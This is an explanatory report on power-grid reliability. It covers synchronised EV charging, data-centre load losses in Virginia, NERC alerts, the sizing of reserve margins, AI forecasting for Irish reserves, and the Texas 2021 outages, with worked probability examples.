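An operator who expects an extra 700 MW at 11:30 p.m. can schedule plants for it. The danger is greater when the timing changes without warning. If an app supplier's update moves the default start from midnight to 11:30 p.m., a demand forecast trained on earlier nights will be 700 MW too low for half an hour. The invented grid's 3 GW of reserve would cover that error, but with 500,000 chargers the error would be 3.5 GW, more than the reserve could cover.

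### New peaks in charging trials

Charging data from real cars has produced such peaks in simulations of local networks. Samende, Akshaya and colleagues (2025), in *Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs*, collected data from 96 British households with electric cars. A company scheduled each car to charge when that household's tariff was lowest, typically between 11:30 p.m. and 5:30 a.m. When the researchers added the measured charging to simulated networks of 120 and 205 homes, a new peak formed at about 1 a.m. It was comparable to the usual evening peak when 20–30% of homes had an electric car, and higher when more homes had one. At its largest, it was four times the evening peak in most of the simulated networks.

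*Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) compared this kind of tariff with central scheduling in a field experiment in Alberta. The researchers randomly divided 202 cars into three groups. One group earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home during off-peak hours. Another earned the same rate at any hour but let software arrange the cars' charging in sequence, and a control group received no incentive. Few transformers serve many electric cars yet, so the researchers assigned the cars to "virtual transformers" of about ten each and added typical household demand.

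The off-peak reward moved charging out of the evening, as intended, but more than doubled the number of times demand exceeded a transformer's capacity, compared with peak periods before the experiment. Central scheduling reduced overloads at peak times without increasing them off-peak, and active users overrode it less than 1% of the time. However, 20 of the 70 cars in the centrally scheduled group left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the off-peak group. Software problems probably explain part of the difference, though some owners may have disliked the scheme.

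Both trials concern street-level equipment. Moving demand out of the evening usually helps the grid as a whole, so the same tariff can help power plants while overloading local transformers. The chargers did not need AI to run at the same time, because a timer and a shared tariff are enough. AI could strengthen the effect if it led more devices to follow prices more closely.

### When programs react to one another

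Automated traders can also change the price to which they respond. Suppose that several battery-trading programs infer from the price how much power the grid lacks, and adjust their output every five minutes to cover a share of the shortage. If their combined response is g times the shortage s, the next shortage is

sₜ₊₁ = (1 − g) × sₜ

Two programs that each cover 30% of the shortage have a combined g of 0.6. A shortage of 300 MW shrinks to 120 MW and then to 48 MW. With ten such programs, g is 3, and the 300 MW shortage becomes a surplus of 600 MW, then a shortage of 1,200 MW, doubling each time until the batteries reach their limits. Each program follows the same cautious rule in both cases, so a successful trial with two of them would not reveal the problem.

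Markets in which batteries submit bids largely prevent this, because the dispatch software accepts only as much power as the grid needs. The risk is higher with devices that respond to a published price without bidding, because the operator learns of their response only after it happens. This example is hypothetical.

### RAND's simulation of AI users on a grid

Researchers at RAND asked whether wider use of AI could make a grid work worse. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, adapted a game-theory model that Wang, Du and colleagues had published in 2020. Its players are generators, which decide how much power to produce, and load aggregators, which decide how much demand to serve. Generators try to keep their costs low and aggregators gain from consumption. All of them lose if supply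 and demand differ, because each player's payoff includes the penalty

λ × |supply − demand|

(with an adjustment for power lost in the wires). In the model, social welfare is the aggregators' total benefit minus the generators' total cost and this penalty.

The players take turns. At each step, the algorithm picks one player at random to revise its decision. A player whose communications have failed repeats its last action. Otherwise, it chooses action a with a probability that depends on the payoff u(a):

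exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

The sum covers every action a′ available to the player. A higher T makes the best action more likely, but worse ones remain possible. With T = 1 and two actions, worth 0 and −3, a player would choose the worse one about 5% of the time.

In the main test, AI users could choose from all possible actions, while the others could choose only actions close to their current one, because the team assumed that people can evaluate fewer options and avoid large changes. The team tested 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI users in each of the two groups, generators and aggregators, and also tested six AI users in only one group. They ran each setting 50 times, with 1,000 iterations per run.

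With one AI user of each kind, welfare rose steadily but slowly, to an average of about −15,000. With a few more, it rose faster and stayed fairly stable. (The paper gives this number as three in one place and six in another.) As AI use spread further, welfare rose faster still, but more runs then drifted from the best level towards a worse equilibrium at around −4.5 million.

Tapia and colleagues attribute the drift to the size of the AI users' mistakes. As an invented example, suppose an ordinary player can change its output by 10 MW per turn and an AI user by 200 MW. The next player can correct an ordinary player's mistake, but undoing an AI user's 200 MW mistake takes 20 good turns by ordinary players, during which other AI users may make more mistakes. When the team limited AI users to nearby actions, like ordinary players, the runs settled at about −970,000. This avoided the worst outcome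 but lost much of what a few unrestricted AI users had achieved.

The other AI capabilities had no comparable effect. In separate tests, the team let AI users act more often, halved their risk of losing communications, and made them more likely to choose the best action. Welfare rose to a stable level in each case. However, in at least the test of faster decisions, every player was limited to nearby actions, so that test does not show what would happen if AI users could both act faster and make large changes.

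The result depends heavily on one algorithm, and the team could not fully reproduce the original model. Like the original, their version had a stable equilibrium far below zero, but it also had a better, less stable level near zero. Runs drifted from the better level to the worse one even before the team distinguished AI users from other players. In that baseline, every player could choose from all actions, as AI users could later. Better forecasting or reasoning plays no part in the drift. Restricting players' choices may therefore stabilise this algorithm, and AI, as modelled, may remove that restriction.

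The outcome is also a welfare score rather than a blackout. The model has no overloaded lines, cascading failures, or central operator who could correct several players at once. Players move one at a time, so the results don't cover simultaneous reactions like those of the car chargers. RAND published the study as a working paper without formal peer review, though the team thanks anonymous conference reviewers for comments. The results can't be used to estimate the risk to a real grid, but they are a reason to test automated systems at several levels of adoption, because the settings with few AI users looked fine.

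### Data centres that disconnect together

In the largest measured cases of synchronised behaviour, automatic protection equipment disconnected data centres in northern Virginia. The equipment follows fixed settings, and AI dispatch had no part in these events, though some of the data centres may have been running AI models.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230-kilovolt line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Short circuits are often temporary, so automatic switches disconnect the line and then try to reconnect it. This one was permanent, and the attempts to reconnect the line from both ends produced six faults in 82 seconds. NERC's *Incident Review* found that the grid's protection cleared each fault properly, within 42 to 66 milliseconds. Each time, voltage in the area dropped briefly to 25–40% of normal.

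Data centres switch to batteries during a voltage dip to keep their computers running. Many battery systems return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres also count the dips and, typically after three within a minute, move to backup power until someone reconnects them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW disconnected and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand, all from data centres. Utility equipment did not disconnect any of it.

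The designers of both automatic systems had good reasons for their settings. Repeated attempts to reconnect a line restore service quickly after a temporary fault, and repeated voltage dips are a sensible reason to disconnect from the grid. Together, the two systems turned a fault on one line into a loss of demand larger than the output of a big nuclear reactor. The frequency rose only to 60.047 hertz, and operators lowered the voltage by switching off equipment that supports it.

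A larger event followed two years later. At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, part of another 230-kilovolt line came loose, and about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand moved to backup power. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's preliminary findings alongside those of Dominion, the local utility. The first wave took 2,970 MW off the grid. This drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused a second wave of 1,099 MW. (The two waves add up to more than the estimated total.) Frequency reached 60.092 hertz. PJM brought the imbalance back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, and the data centres returned within half an hour.

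PJM reports that the July 2026 event had no significant effect on reliability, but calls it the largest of its kind it has experienced. The earlier events, in July 2024 and February 2025, were each about 1,500 MW. The July 2026 disconnections also became self-reinforcing, because the first group's response created the condition that triggered the second. Because data centres are concentrated in a small area, one voltage dip can reach thousands of similar devices at once. Those in Loudoun County alone can draw up to about 4,250 MW.

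These events left the grid with too little demand, whereas most of the forecasting and dispatch errors described so far would leave it with too little supply. They show that thousands of automatic devices with reasonable settings can act together within seconds, and that engineers may not know this beforehand. According to NERC (2026), planning studies did not predict the earlier load losses that led it to issue a lower-level alert in September 2025. None of this shows that AI dispatch would behave the same way.

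### NERC's Level 3 alert

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level, about data centres and other large computing loads. It was the third such alert in NERC's history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to large reductions and oscillations in demand that occur within seconds and leave little or no time to respond. The oscillations are more closely linked to AI. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* cites a separate NERC warning that training AI models can cause extreme fluctuations in power use. These warnings concern how much electricity computers draw, not AI deciding how to run the grid.

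The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies. They include collecting the settings that determine when a data centre disconnects and reconnects, studying which faults could make many data centres disconnect at once, and installing recorders to capture what happens. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but the actions are not mandatory and carry no penalties. The July event took place while companies were still preparing their reports, so it provides little evidence about whether the actions work.

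### Delays, ramp limits, diversity and testing

Randomised delays are inexpensive and work well against sudden jumps. Britain has required them in new home chargers since 2022, with a default delay of up to ten minutes. They could also reduce the overreaction of the trading programs in the earlier example. If each of the ten programs acted in only one interval out of five, chosen at random, their average combined response would fall from 3 times the shortage to 0.6 times. But a ten-minute delay doesn't help with a peak that lasts three hours, and a data centre can't wait even a second to protect its computers from a voltage dip, though it can stagger its return to the grid.

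Ramp limits cap how quickly a group of devices may change its total demand. At 20 MW per minute, the 700 MW of car charging would take 35 minutes to build up, giving power plants time to adjust their output. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC recommended that operators agree on such limits with large customers for connecting and reconnecting. The 3,800 MW that returned within half an hour in July 2026 averaged at least 127 MW per minute. But the same limit would also slow a battery's response to a fall in frequency, so emergency responses need an exemption.

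Supplier diversity protects against common-mode failure, the simultaneous failure of several components through one shared cause. Suppose one company's software controls all 100,000 chargers and has a 1% chance each year of an update that starts them all at the wrong time, adding 700 MW of demand. A grid with 500 MW of spare reserve couldn't cover that jump. With four independent suppliers of equal size, each with the same 1% chance, at least one would make this mistake in about 4% of years, but each mistake would add only 175 MW. At least three suppliers would have to fail at once to exceed the reserve. Even if all failures in the same year counted as simultaneous, the chance of that would be about four in a million each year.

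That calculation holds only if the suppliers are independent. Four apps that follow the same tariff will still start together, and four trading programs that use the same weather forecast may make the same mistake. Companies can also copy a design without sharing a supplier. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues that data-centre companies reused designs from one campus to the next and that "correlated design produced correlated tripping". His explanation is plausible, but the official accounts of the July 2026 event do not test it.

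Diversity can also conflict with coordination. Central scheduling gave the best results in Alberta, and a scheduler that controlled all 100,000 chargers could keep their peak at 350 MW. But it could also start charging every car at once by mistake. Engineers can reduce this risk by building the random delay and a safe default schedule into each charger, so that both still work if the central software fails. Samende and colleagues propose instead that the network operator pay several charging companies to spread out their demand, which would leave control divided among those companies. They describe the payments but don't report how much the scheme lowered the peak.

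Coordinated testing would probably have done the most to prevent the Virginia events. Each data centre and the line's switches worked as their owners had set them to, so testing each one separately would have found nothing wrong. Finding the problem required simulating both sets of rules together and noticing that the third dip would come within a minute. The grid company could then have spaced out its attempts to reconnect the line, or the data centres could have changed how they counted dips. NERC's alert also recommends testing new sites, where possible, with their computers running and the voltage 10% above and below normal. Such tests would help with high voltage like that which caused the second wave in 2026, but a 10% change is far milder than the dips of 2024.

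Simulations need accurate settings, which owners often don't share. Savalia reports that when planners are in doubt, ERCOT tells them to assume that a data centre will disconnect if voltage stays below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds and will not reconnect during the simulation. Owners whose data centres perform better therefore have a reason to say so. Rules requiring data centres to stay connected through ordinary voltage dips took effect in Texas on 1 August 2026, and PJM expects NERC's national equivalent in 2027. The trading example and RAND's simulation both looked stable while only a few users took part, so comparable tests for charging companies, building controls and trading programs would have to include many suppliers responding to the same price at once, at the level of adoption expected in a few years.

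## How thin reserves change the effect of an error

A wrong forecast, a false reading or a surge of synchronised car charging can leave people without power if the grid has too little spare capacity at that moment. In the invented grid, 3 GW of reserve absorbed a 2 GW forecast error. With 1.5 GW of reserve, the same error would have left the operator 500 MW short.

### The shortage calculation

Let E be the forecast error for net load (positive when the grid needs more power than planned), O the output lost through unplanned outages, and R the reserve that operators can bring into use in time. A shortage occurs when

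E + O > R

If we leave outages aside for now and assume that forecast errors at the evening peak follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1,000 MW, a system with 3,000 MW of reserve runs short only when the error exceeds three standard deviations. The probability of that is 0.135%. With 2,000 MW of reserve, an error of more than two standard deviations is enough, and the probability is 2.28%.

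Now suppose the model starts to forecast demand 500 MW too low on average, perhaps because a new data centre has opened since it was trained. This brings both grids half a standard deviation closer to a shortage.

| Reserve | Unbiased forecast | Forecast 500 MW too low on average | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 MW | 0.135% (0.5 evenings a year) | 0.62% (2.3 evenings) | 0.49 percentage points |
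| 2,000 MW | 2.28% (8.3 evenings a year) | 6.68% (24 evenings) | 4.41 percentage points |

The same bias adds about nine times as much to the probability of a shortage in the grid with less reserve. That is 16 more evenings of shortage a year, compared with fewer than two in the other grid. The proportional increase is larger in the grid with more reserve, where the bias multiplies the risk by 4.6 instead of 2.9, but customers are affected by the number of shortages. A real operator would probably notice such a bias within weeks and correct for it, so these figures show how sensitive each grid is to the bias, not how often it would fail.

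### Outages and extreme errors

The example can also include a 1,200 MW plant that has a 5% chance of failing on any given evening. If its failures are unrelated to the forecast errors, the probability of a shortage with 3,000 MW of reserve and an unbiased forecast rises from 0.135% to 0.31%. If the plant instead fails on exactly the 5% of evenings when demand is furthest above the forecast, the probability is 3.6%, more than eleven times as high. That is the worst possible pattern, but severe cold does raise demand above the forecast and cause plants to fail at the same time, as it did in Winter Storm Elliott. An operator who treats plant failures and forecast errors as unrelated will hold too little reserve, as will one who treats forecast errors in neighbouring areas as unrelated.

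Forecast errors may also have heavy tails, which means that very large errors occur more often than the normal distribution implies. Suppose that the standard deviation of the error is 833 MW on 98% of evenings and 4,000 MW on the other 2%, when the weather is unlike anything in the training data. The standard deviation over all evenings is still 1,000 MW, so the usual summary of the forecast's accuracy would look the same.

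| | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a shortage with 2,000 MW of reserve | 2.28% | 1.42% |
| Chance of a shortage with 3,000 MW of reserve | 0.135% | 0.47% |
| Average size of a shortage with 3,000 MW of reserve | 280 MW | 2,200 MW |

With 2,000 MW of reserve, the grid with heavy-tailed forecast errors has fewer shortages than the grid with normal errors, because its forecasts are better on ordinary evenings. With 3,000 MW, it has 3.5 times as many shortages, and the average shortage is about eight times as large. Increasing the reserve from 2,000 to 3,000 MW prevents 94% of shortages if errors are normal, but only about two thirds if they have heavy tails.

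It is hard to measure how heavy the tails are on a real grid, because extreme evenings are rare. The American Public Power Association quotes a NERC warning that demand in the most extreme winter conditions can exceed forecasts by as much as 25%. That figure very likely refers to forecasts of the winter peak made months earlier. Day-ahead errors should be much smaller, because by then forecasters can see the cold coming.

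### One day in ten years

Planners use similar arithmetic to decide how many plants a region needs. Their usual measure is the loss-of-load expectation, the average number of days per year on which available capacity falls below demand:

LOLE = Σ P(capacity on day d < demand on day d)

where the sum covers every day of the year. The common North American criterion is 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years. ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability body, explains that the target reserve margins of PJM and MISO are the amounts needed to meet this criterion.

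A small grid might have ten 100 MW plants, each out of service 5% of the time, and demand that reaches 800 MW on 20 days a year. A shortage occurs on one of those days if at least three plants are out at once, which has a probability of 1.15% if they fail independently. The loss-of-load expectation is 20 × 1.15% = 0.23 days a year, more than twice the criterion. Adding an eleventh plant raises the planning reserve margin from 19% to 31% and lowers the expectation to 0.03 days a year, because at least four plants would then have to be out. A larger grid can meet the criterion with a smaller percentage margin, because losing a few plants matters less.

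The criterion counts days with a shortage, whatever the size or length of each shortage. An evening when 50 MW of customers lose power for ten minutes counts the same as one when 5,000 MW lose it for ten hours. Two grids could meet the criterion equally well even if, as in the heavy-tailed example, shortages in one were eight times as large. NERC therefore also looks at the expected hours of shortage and the expected unserved energy, which is the average number of megawatt-hours that customers need but don't receive. In *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, a presentation to FERC, Moura and Hegerle (2026) describe NERC's risk ratings as a combination of reserve margins, the one-day-in-ten-years criterion and separate criteria for lost load.

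### Capacity that can't help in time

A region with an ample planning margin can still run short of operating reserve if the day-ahead forecast is too low, because plants that are off may take hours to start. Suppose the invented grid's running plants can produce 38 GW. It has another 12 GW of steam plants, which give it a comfortable planning margin, but they are cold and need ten hours to start. If the forecast net load for seven o'clock was 35 GW and the actual load is 39 GW, the grid is 1 GW short while the steam plants sit idle.

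Other capacity may be broken or under repair, and batteries may be empty. DiGangi (2026), in *Deployable reserves shrinking as coal, gas forced outage rates rise*, reports NERC's finding that the energy unavailable in 2025 rose by 39.8 terawatt-hours for coal plants and 19.1 terawatt-hours for gas plants. Together, these increases are equivalent to losing another 6.7 GW for the whole year.

In the winter of 2025–26, Texas had a reserve margin of 36%, yet its grid had a 1.8% chance of controlled load shedding on January's forecast peak day, according to S&P Global. That day alone would use almost a fifth of the yearly allowance under the one-day-in-ten-years criterion.

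The 36% margin also depends on what counts as available. *ERCOT Still Has a Winter Reliability Problem* (Life:Powered, 2026), published by a Texas advocacy group, puts the margin for the same winter at 10.1%. That estimate uses the state's record winter demand and credits wind farms with only 12% of their installed capacity.

The Texas margin for the coming winter depends most on how much power batteries are assumed to deliver. ERCOT now expects them to provide 58% of their installed capacity in the peak hours, up from 26% a year earlier. Life:Powered's margin stays at about 10% with the new assumption but falls to 6.7% with the old one. The group argues for the lower figure because batteries averaged only about 6% of their capacity during the worst night of Storm Fern. That is weak evidence of what they could deliver, since demand was moderate and they may not have been needed. But the concern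 about how long they can discharge is sound, because a battery that can cover a two-hour summer peak may be empty halfway through a winter night.

### Reserve margins in late 2026

NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026) finds that 13 of the 23 areas it covers face challenges in meeting demand over the next ten years. NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW, which is 24% of the 2025 peak according to Utility Dive, and winter peak demand to grow by 245 GW. Power Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources* (2026) lists five areas that reach NERC's "high" risk category by 2030: MISO from 2028, and PJM, Texas and two western areas from 2029. High risk means planned resources fall short of a reserve target or of NERC's criteria for lost load. PJM's reserve margin is likely to shrink from nearly 30% to about 14%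 in 2030, according to The Spokesman-Review.

These margins depend on uncertain forecasts. NERC uses the midpoint of the possible peaks, so the actual peak has an even chance of being higher. If the peak turns out 5% above the midpoint, a 15% margin shrinks to 9.5%. A NERC summary shows that the ten-year growth projection has also risen, from 55 GW in the 2022 edition to 80, 132 and now 224 GW.

*Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026) argues that the risk may be less severe than NERC suggests. It gives more credit to imports from other regions and to power plants that will probably be connected, and it says the demand forecasts may be too high. But NERC's John Moura told reporters that the forecasts already leave out many proposed data centres. A projection that has quadrupled in three years could be wrong in either direction, and the margins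 for the next two or three years deserve more trust than those for 2035. New York's grid operator expects a shortfall of about 225 MW in 2033, growing to 1,850 MW by 2036 (Walton, 2026, *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033*).

In its 2026–27 winter assessment, released on 18 November 2026, NERC found the grid in a better position than a year earlier. In the 2025–26 assessment, it had expected peak demand to grow by 20.2 GW, more than twice as much as new capacity, S&P Global reported. Since then, the number of areas at elevated risk has fallen from seven to three, and more than 26 GW of new winter capacity has come online, about 9 GW of it batteries, according to iEnergeia.gr's *Στο «κόκκινο» για χειμερινά μπλακ άουτ πολιτείες των ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report based on American coverage. Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*,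 adds that parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could still fall short if transmission or pipeline limits coincide with extreme weather.

FERC also counts more generation than last winter, but it is more cautious and says demand from data centres leaves a smaller margin for error in extreme cold, according to The Times Leader's *Federal regulator warns electric grid at risk in winter cold* (2026). MISO has offers of 134.7 GW for an expected winter peak of 113.4 GW, a surplus of about 19%. It still warns of tighter margins and steep rises in evening demand, according to T&D World's *MISO Reports Sufficient Capacity for Winter 2026-2027*.

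Britain's margin looks thinner, but its calculated risk is lower. *Grid Margin of Error* (ENB Research Desk, 2026), an opinionated newsletter that quotes NESO's outlook at length, reports that NESO expects a surplus of 5.9 GW this winter, or 9.5% of peak demand in an average cold spell, and a loss-of-load expectation of less than 0.1 hours a year. The North American criterion counts days instead of hours, but if a typical shortage lasted three hours, 0.1 hours a year would mean one shortage in 30 years, compared with one in ten under that criterion. The margin percentages are not directly comparable either, because the operators differ in how they discount plants that might not be available.

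NESO also changed its method this year. It used to model demand and wind separately and then reduce the wind output assumed at times of high demand. It now subtracts the wind output in each past half-hour from the demand in that same half-hour. This seems a better way to capture how often cold, still evenings occur, provided the historical record contains enough of them. But under the old method the margin would be 5.2 GW, which is 0.9 GW less than last winter, whereas the headline figures show a fall of only 0.2 GW. In a deliberately harsh scenario, the energy consultant Kathryn Porter assumed less wind output and halved the expected imports, which left a margin of 0.47 GW. A 2 GW forecast error would equal about a third of NESO's headline margin and more than four times Porter's.

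### Sizing reserves with AI in Ireland

The operators on the island of Ireland size their reserve mainly to cover the sudden loss of the largest single infeed, which is the most power that any one generator or undersea cable is supplying at the time. The largest infeed is about 500 MW on a system with a peak demand of 7.5 GW, and a new cable to France will raise it to about 700 MW. From May 2027, the operators plan to buy reserve a day ahead. At 9 a.m., before the markets that determine the flows on the cables have closed, they will have to forecast the largest infeed for every half-hour until 11 p.m. the next day.

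Moshari, Cloonan and colleagues tested an AI model for this task in *Day-Ahead Forecasting of Largest Single Infeed/Outfeed on the Irish Power Grid*. EirGrid, the grid operator in the Republic of Ireland, developed the model with the software company GridZero.ai. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, applied to series of grid data. Its inputs include forecasts of demand, wind and solar output and the availability of large plants and cables. It predicts the output of each large generator and the flow on each cable, and the largest of these values is the infeed to cover. It also gives a range around each prediction.

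The team used data from August 2022 to August 2024, with the first 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the last 10% for testing. They compared the model with the schedule available at 9 a.m. the day before and with a conventional calculation made eight hours ahead, when much more is known. The table also covers the largest outfeed, which is the biggest export on a single cable. Losing it would leave the grid with too much power.

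| Method | Error for largest infeed | Error for largest outfeed |
|---|---|---|
| AI model, day ahead | 44.5 MW (9.8%) | 12.7 MW |
| Existing schedule, day ahead | 89.7 MW (19.9%) | 21.9 MW |
| Conventional calculation, 8 hours ahead | 39.3 MW (8.7%) | 6.1 MW |

The AI model halved the day-ahead error for infeeds and nearly matched the calculation that had far more information. For outfeeds, its error was twice that of the eight-hour calculation. Moshari and colleagues estimate that the forecasts could cut the cost of reserve by around 15% if operators bought enough reserve for each half-hour to cover the 95% level of the forecast, instead of a fixed amount all day.

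Part of that saving carries no extra risk, since a grid doesn't need 500 MW of reserve when its largest source is supplying 350 MW. The risk from the rest depends on whether the 95% level is right. Even if it is, the largest infeed will exceed it in 5% of half-hours, or two to three times a day. Customers would be at risk only if that source failed during one of those half-hours. If there were five such failures a year at random times, the reserve would be too small about once in four years, perhaps by only a few tens of megawatts. But the study found that the largest infeed tends to rise when demand is high and wind is low, so the model's underestimates could cluster on evenings when the grid has little other spare capacity.

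Moshari and colleagues show a likely saving, but they do not report how often the actual infeed exceeded the 95% level, or by how much, so readers cannot tell from their results how often the reserve would fall short. The test ran from 6 June to 14 August 2024 (the paper calls this five weeks, though the dates span ten), so it included no winter evenings. The training data also predate the French cable, which will change the size of the largest infeed and the flows on the other cables. The model is not in operational use, and the team plans longer tests with more unusual conditions before any decision to adopt it.

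### Do better forecasts justify smaller buffers?

Operators and their suppliers hope that better forecasts will let them buy less reserve. Moshari and colleagues give this as a reason for their work, and the stated aim of NESO's project on reserve setting is to lower costs. But the smaller reserve may be too small when the grid needs it, because average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in the worst hours.

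Suppose a new model cuts the standard deviation of forecast errors from 1,000 to 800 MW, and the operator keeps its reserve at three standard deviations, which is now 2,400 MW. The table gives the probability of a shortage if the errors are normally distributed.

| Situation | Old model, 3,000 MW of reserve | New model, 2,400 MW | New model, 3,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else goes wrong | 0.135% | 0.135% | 0.009% |
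| Forecast 500 MW too low on average | 0.62% | 0.88% | 0.09% |
| A 1,200 MW plant fails | 3.6% | 6.7% | 1.2% |

By the operator's own measure, the smaller reserve is as safe as before. But if a large plant fails, a shortage is almost twice as likely, because a smaller reserve has to cover the same loss. To keep that risk at 3.6%, the operator would need 2,640 MW, so it could still cut the reserve by 360 MW, but not by the full 600. The worry about thinner reserves is justified when operators shrink the whole reserve in proportion to the forecast error, even though they hold part of it for other reasons.

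The worry is weaker when AI varies the reserve from day to day. Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 600 MW on 90% of days and 2,000 MW on the remaining, volatile days. With a fixed reserve of 3,000 MW, the probability of a shortage is 0.67%, nearly all of it on the volatile days. If a model can identify those days, the operator could hold 6,000 MW on them and 2,000 MW on the others. The average reserve would fall by a fifth, to 2,400 MW, and the probability of a shortage would fall to 0.05%. ERCOT has acknowledged that its annual figure may sometimes be too low, which suggests that real operators could also benefit from varying their reserves.

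The benefit depends on recognising the volatile days. When the model misses one, the grid has 2,000 MW of reserve on a day when it needs 6,000 MW, and the probability of a shortage is 16%. In this example, the model would have to miss about 39% of the volatile days before the grid did worse than with the fixed reserve. That is a wide margin, but a record cold snap is the kind of day a model might miss, and the largest shortages would then occur on the days it missed. A minimum reserve that the model can't reduce would limit the damage but give up part of the saving.

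So far the evidence for this worry is limited to stated intentions and calculations like these. The Irish model has not gone into service, and the designs published by NESO and MISO don't include a record of shortages before and after adoption. Such a record would have to compare equally severe evenings, because almost any reserve would look sufficient in a mild winter.

### AI that adds to reserves

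AI can also increase the reserve itself. The best evidence is the RAND model of a cold European week, in which automatic building controls more than doubled energy reserves. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) describes the model in full. It uses PyPSA, an open-source program that simulates power systems.

The effect is large because reserves are small compared with demand. If a grid has 100 GW available and demand is 96 GW, it has 4 GW in reserve. A 5% cut in demand frees 4.8 GW, which raises the reserve to 8.8 GW. The same cut would increase a larger reserve by a smaller proportion, so the "more than doubled" result depends as much on how tight supply was that week as on the technology.

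The other applications had smaller effects. Shifting demand to cheaper hours helped reserves and smoothed sharp changes in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing, although van Soest and colleagues caution that their method may have missed supply-side benefits. They also found that combining several applications does not necessarily improve every aspect of energy security. They modeled a single week in one region and assumed that the building controls worked as intended throughout.

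Planners' decisions determine whether the extra reserve lasts. NERC's long-term assessment assumes that demand-reduction programs will deliver the expected cuts when operators call on them. Suppose the owners in the example respond to the lower demand by closing 4.8 GW of power plants. The grid again has 4 GW to spare, but it now relies on the building controls to keep demand down. If a faulty update switches them off during the next cold week, demand returns to 96 GW with only 95.2 GW available, and the operator has to find another 800 MW or disconnect customers.

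## Why dependence on few fuels and connections adds to the risk

A grid with plenty of reserve can still lose most of it at once. If thirty gas plants draw on one pipeline, a single fault in the pipeline can stop all of them, including those the operator was counting on as backup. Protection comes from having plants with independent causes of failure, which a count of plants doesn't measure.

### Ten plants with one fuel supply

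Take ten 500 MW units, each unavailable 5% of the time. As with the ten smaller plants in the loss-of-load example, at least three are out about 1.2% of the time if their outages are independent. This is the sum, from k = 3 upwards, of the probability that exactly k units are out:

C(10, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from ten.

Now suppose that all ten units burn gas from one pipeline, which is out 1% of the time. At least three units are then out 1% + 99% × 1.15%, or about 2.1%, of the time. More importantly, a single failure can now take out all 5,000 MW. The table also shows the case of two independent pipelines, each out 1% of the time and each supplying five units.

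| Fuel supply | At least 1,500 MW out | All 5,000 MW out |
|---|---|---|
| Never fails | 1.2% | Practically never |
| One pipeline | 2.1% | 1% |
| Two independent pipelines | 3.1% | 0.01% |

With two pipelines instead of one, large losses are more frequent because either pipeline can fail, but a total loss is a hundred times rarer. Whether this is an improvement depends on the grid's reserve. A grid with 3,000 MW in reserve could normally cover the loss of one pipeline, while a grid with 1,000 MW would have shortages more often than with a single pipeline.

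A planner would see little of this danger in the plants' records. With one pipeline, each unit is unavailable 5.95% of the time instead of 5%. If the planner used that figure but assumed that units fail independently, the estimated chance of losing at least 1,500 MW would be 1.8%, close to the truth, but the estimated chance of losing everything would still be practically zero. Building twenty 250 MW units instead of ten larger ones wouldn't help much. The chance of losing at least 1,500 MW would fall from 1.2% to 0.03% if the fuel never failed, but with one pipeline it would still be slightly over 1%.

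### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, cold weather stopped gas wells and power plants in Texas at the same time, and the power cuts that followed shut down some of the equipment that supplied the gas. The official inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), attributes the emergency to power plants that were unprepared for the cold and to a collapse in gas production. AI did not cause it. Forecasters had warned of an arctic front since early February, and ERCOT told power plants to prepare on 8 February, a week before the worst of the weather.

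Gas wells began to fail around 7 February. Some froze, some lost power, and producers shut others to protect the equipment. Production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana was lowest on 17 February, at less than half its January average. Homes needed more gas for heating just as the supply shrank. Many power plants' contracts did not guarantee them gas or pipeline space, and companies build pipelines mainly for customers who pay for a guarantee.

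Between 8 and 20 February, 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south-central United States had 4,124 outages, reductions in output or failed starts. Freezing caused 44.2% of these and fuel problems, mostly gas shortages, caused 31.4%. Mechanical and electrical faults, which also became more common as the temperature fell, caused another 21%. The cold contributed to all three, though a plant-by-plant record would list them as separate causes. A mix of fuels gave only partial protection. Of the affected units, 58% burned gas and 27% were wind farms, where ice on the blades was a major problem.

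Demand in Texas reached a winter record of 69,871 MW on the evening of 14 February. Plants then failed faster, and at 1:20 a.m. the next morning ERCOT ordered the first 1,000 MW of load shedding. The frequency kept falling, until operators had nine minutes to raise it before relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole Texas grid. They raised it in time, but an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable for more than two days, and operators had to ration power, shedding as much as 20,000 MW of load.

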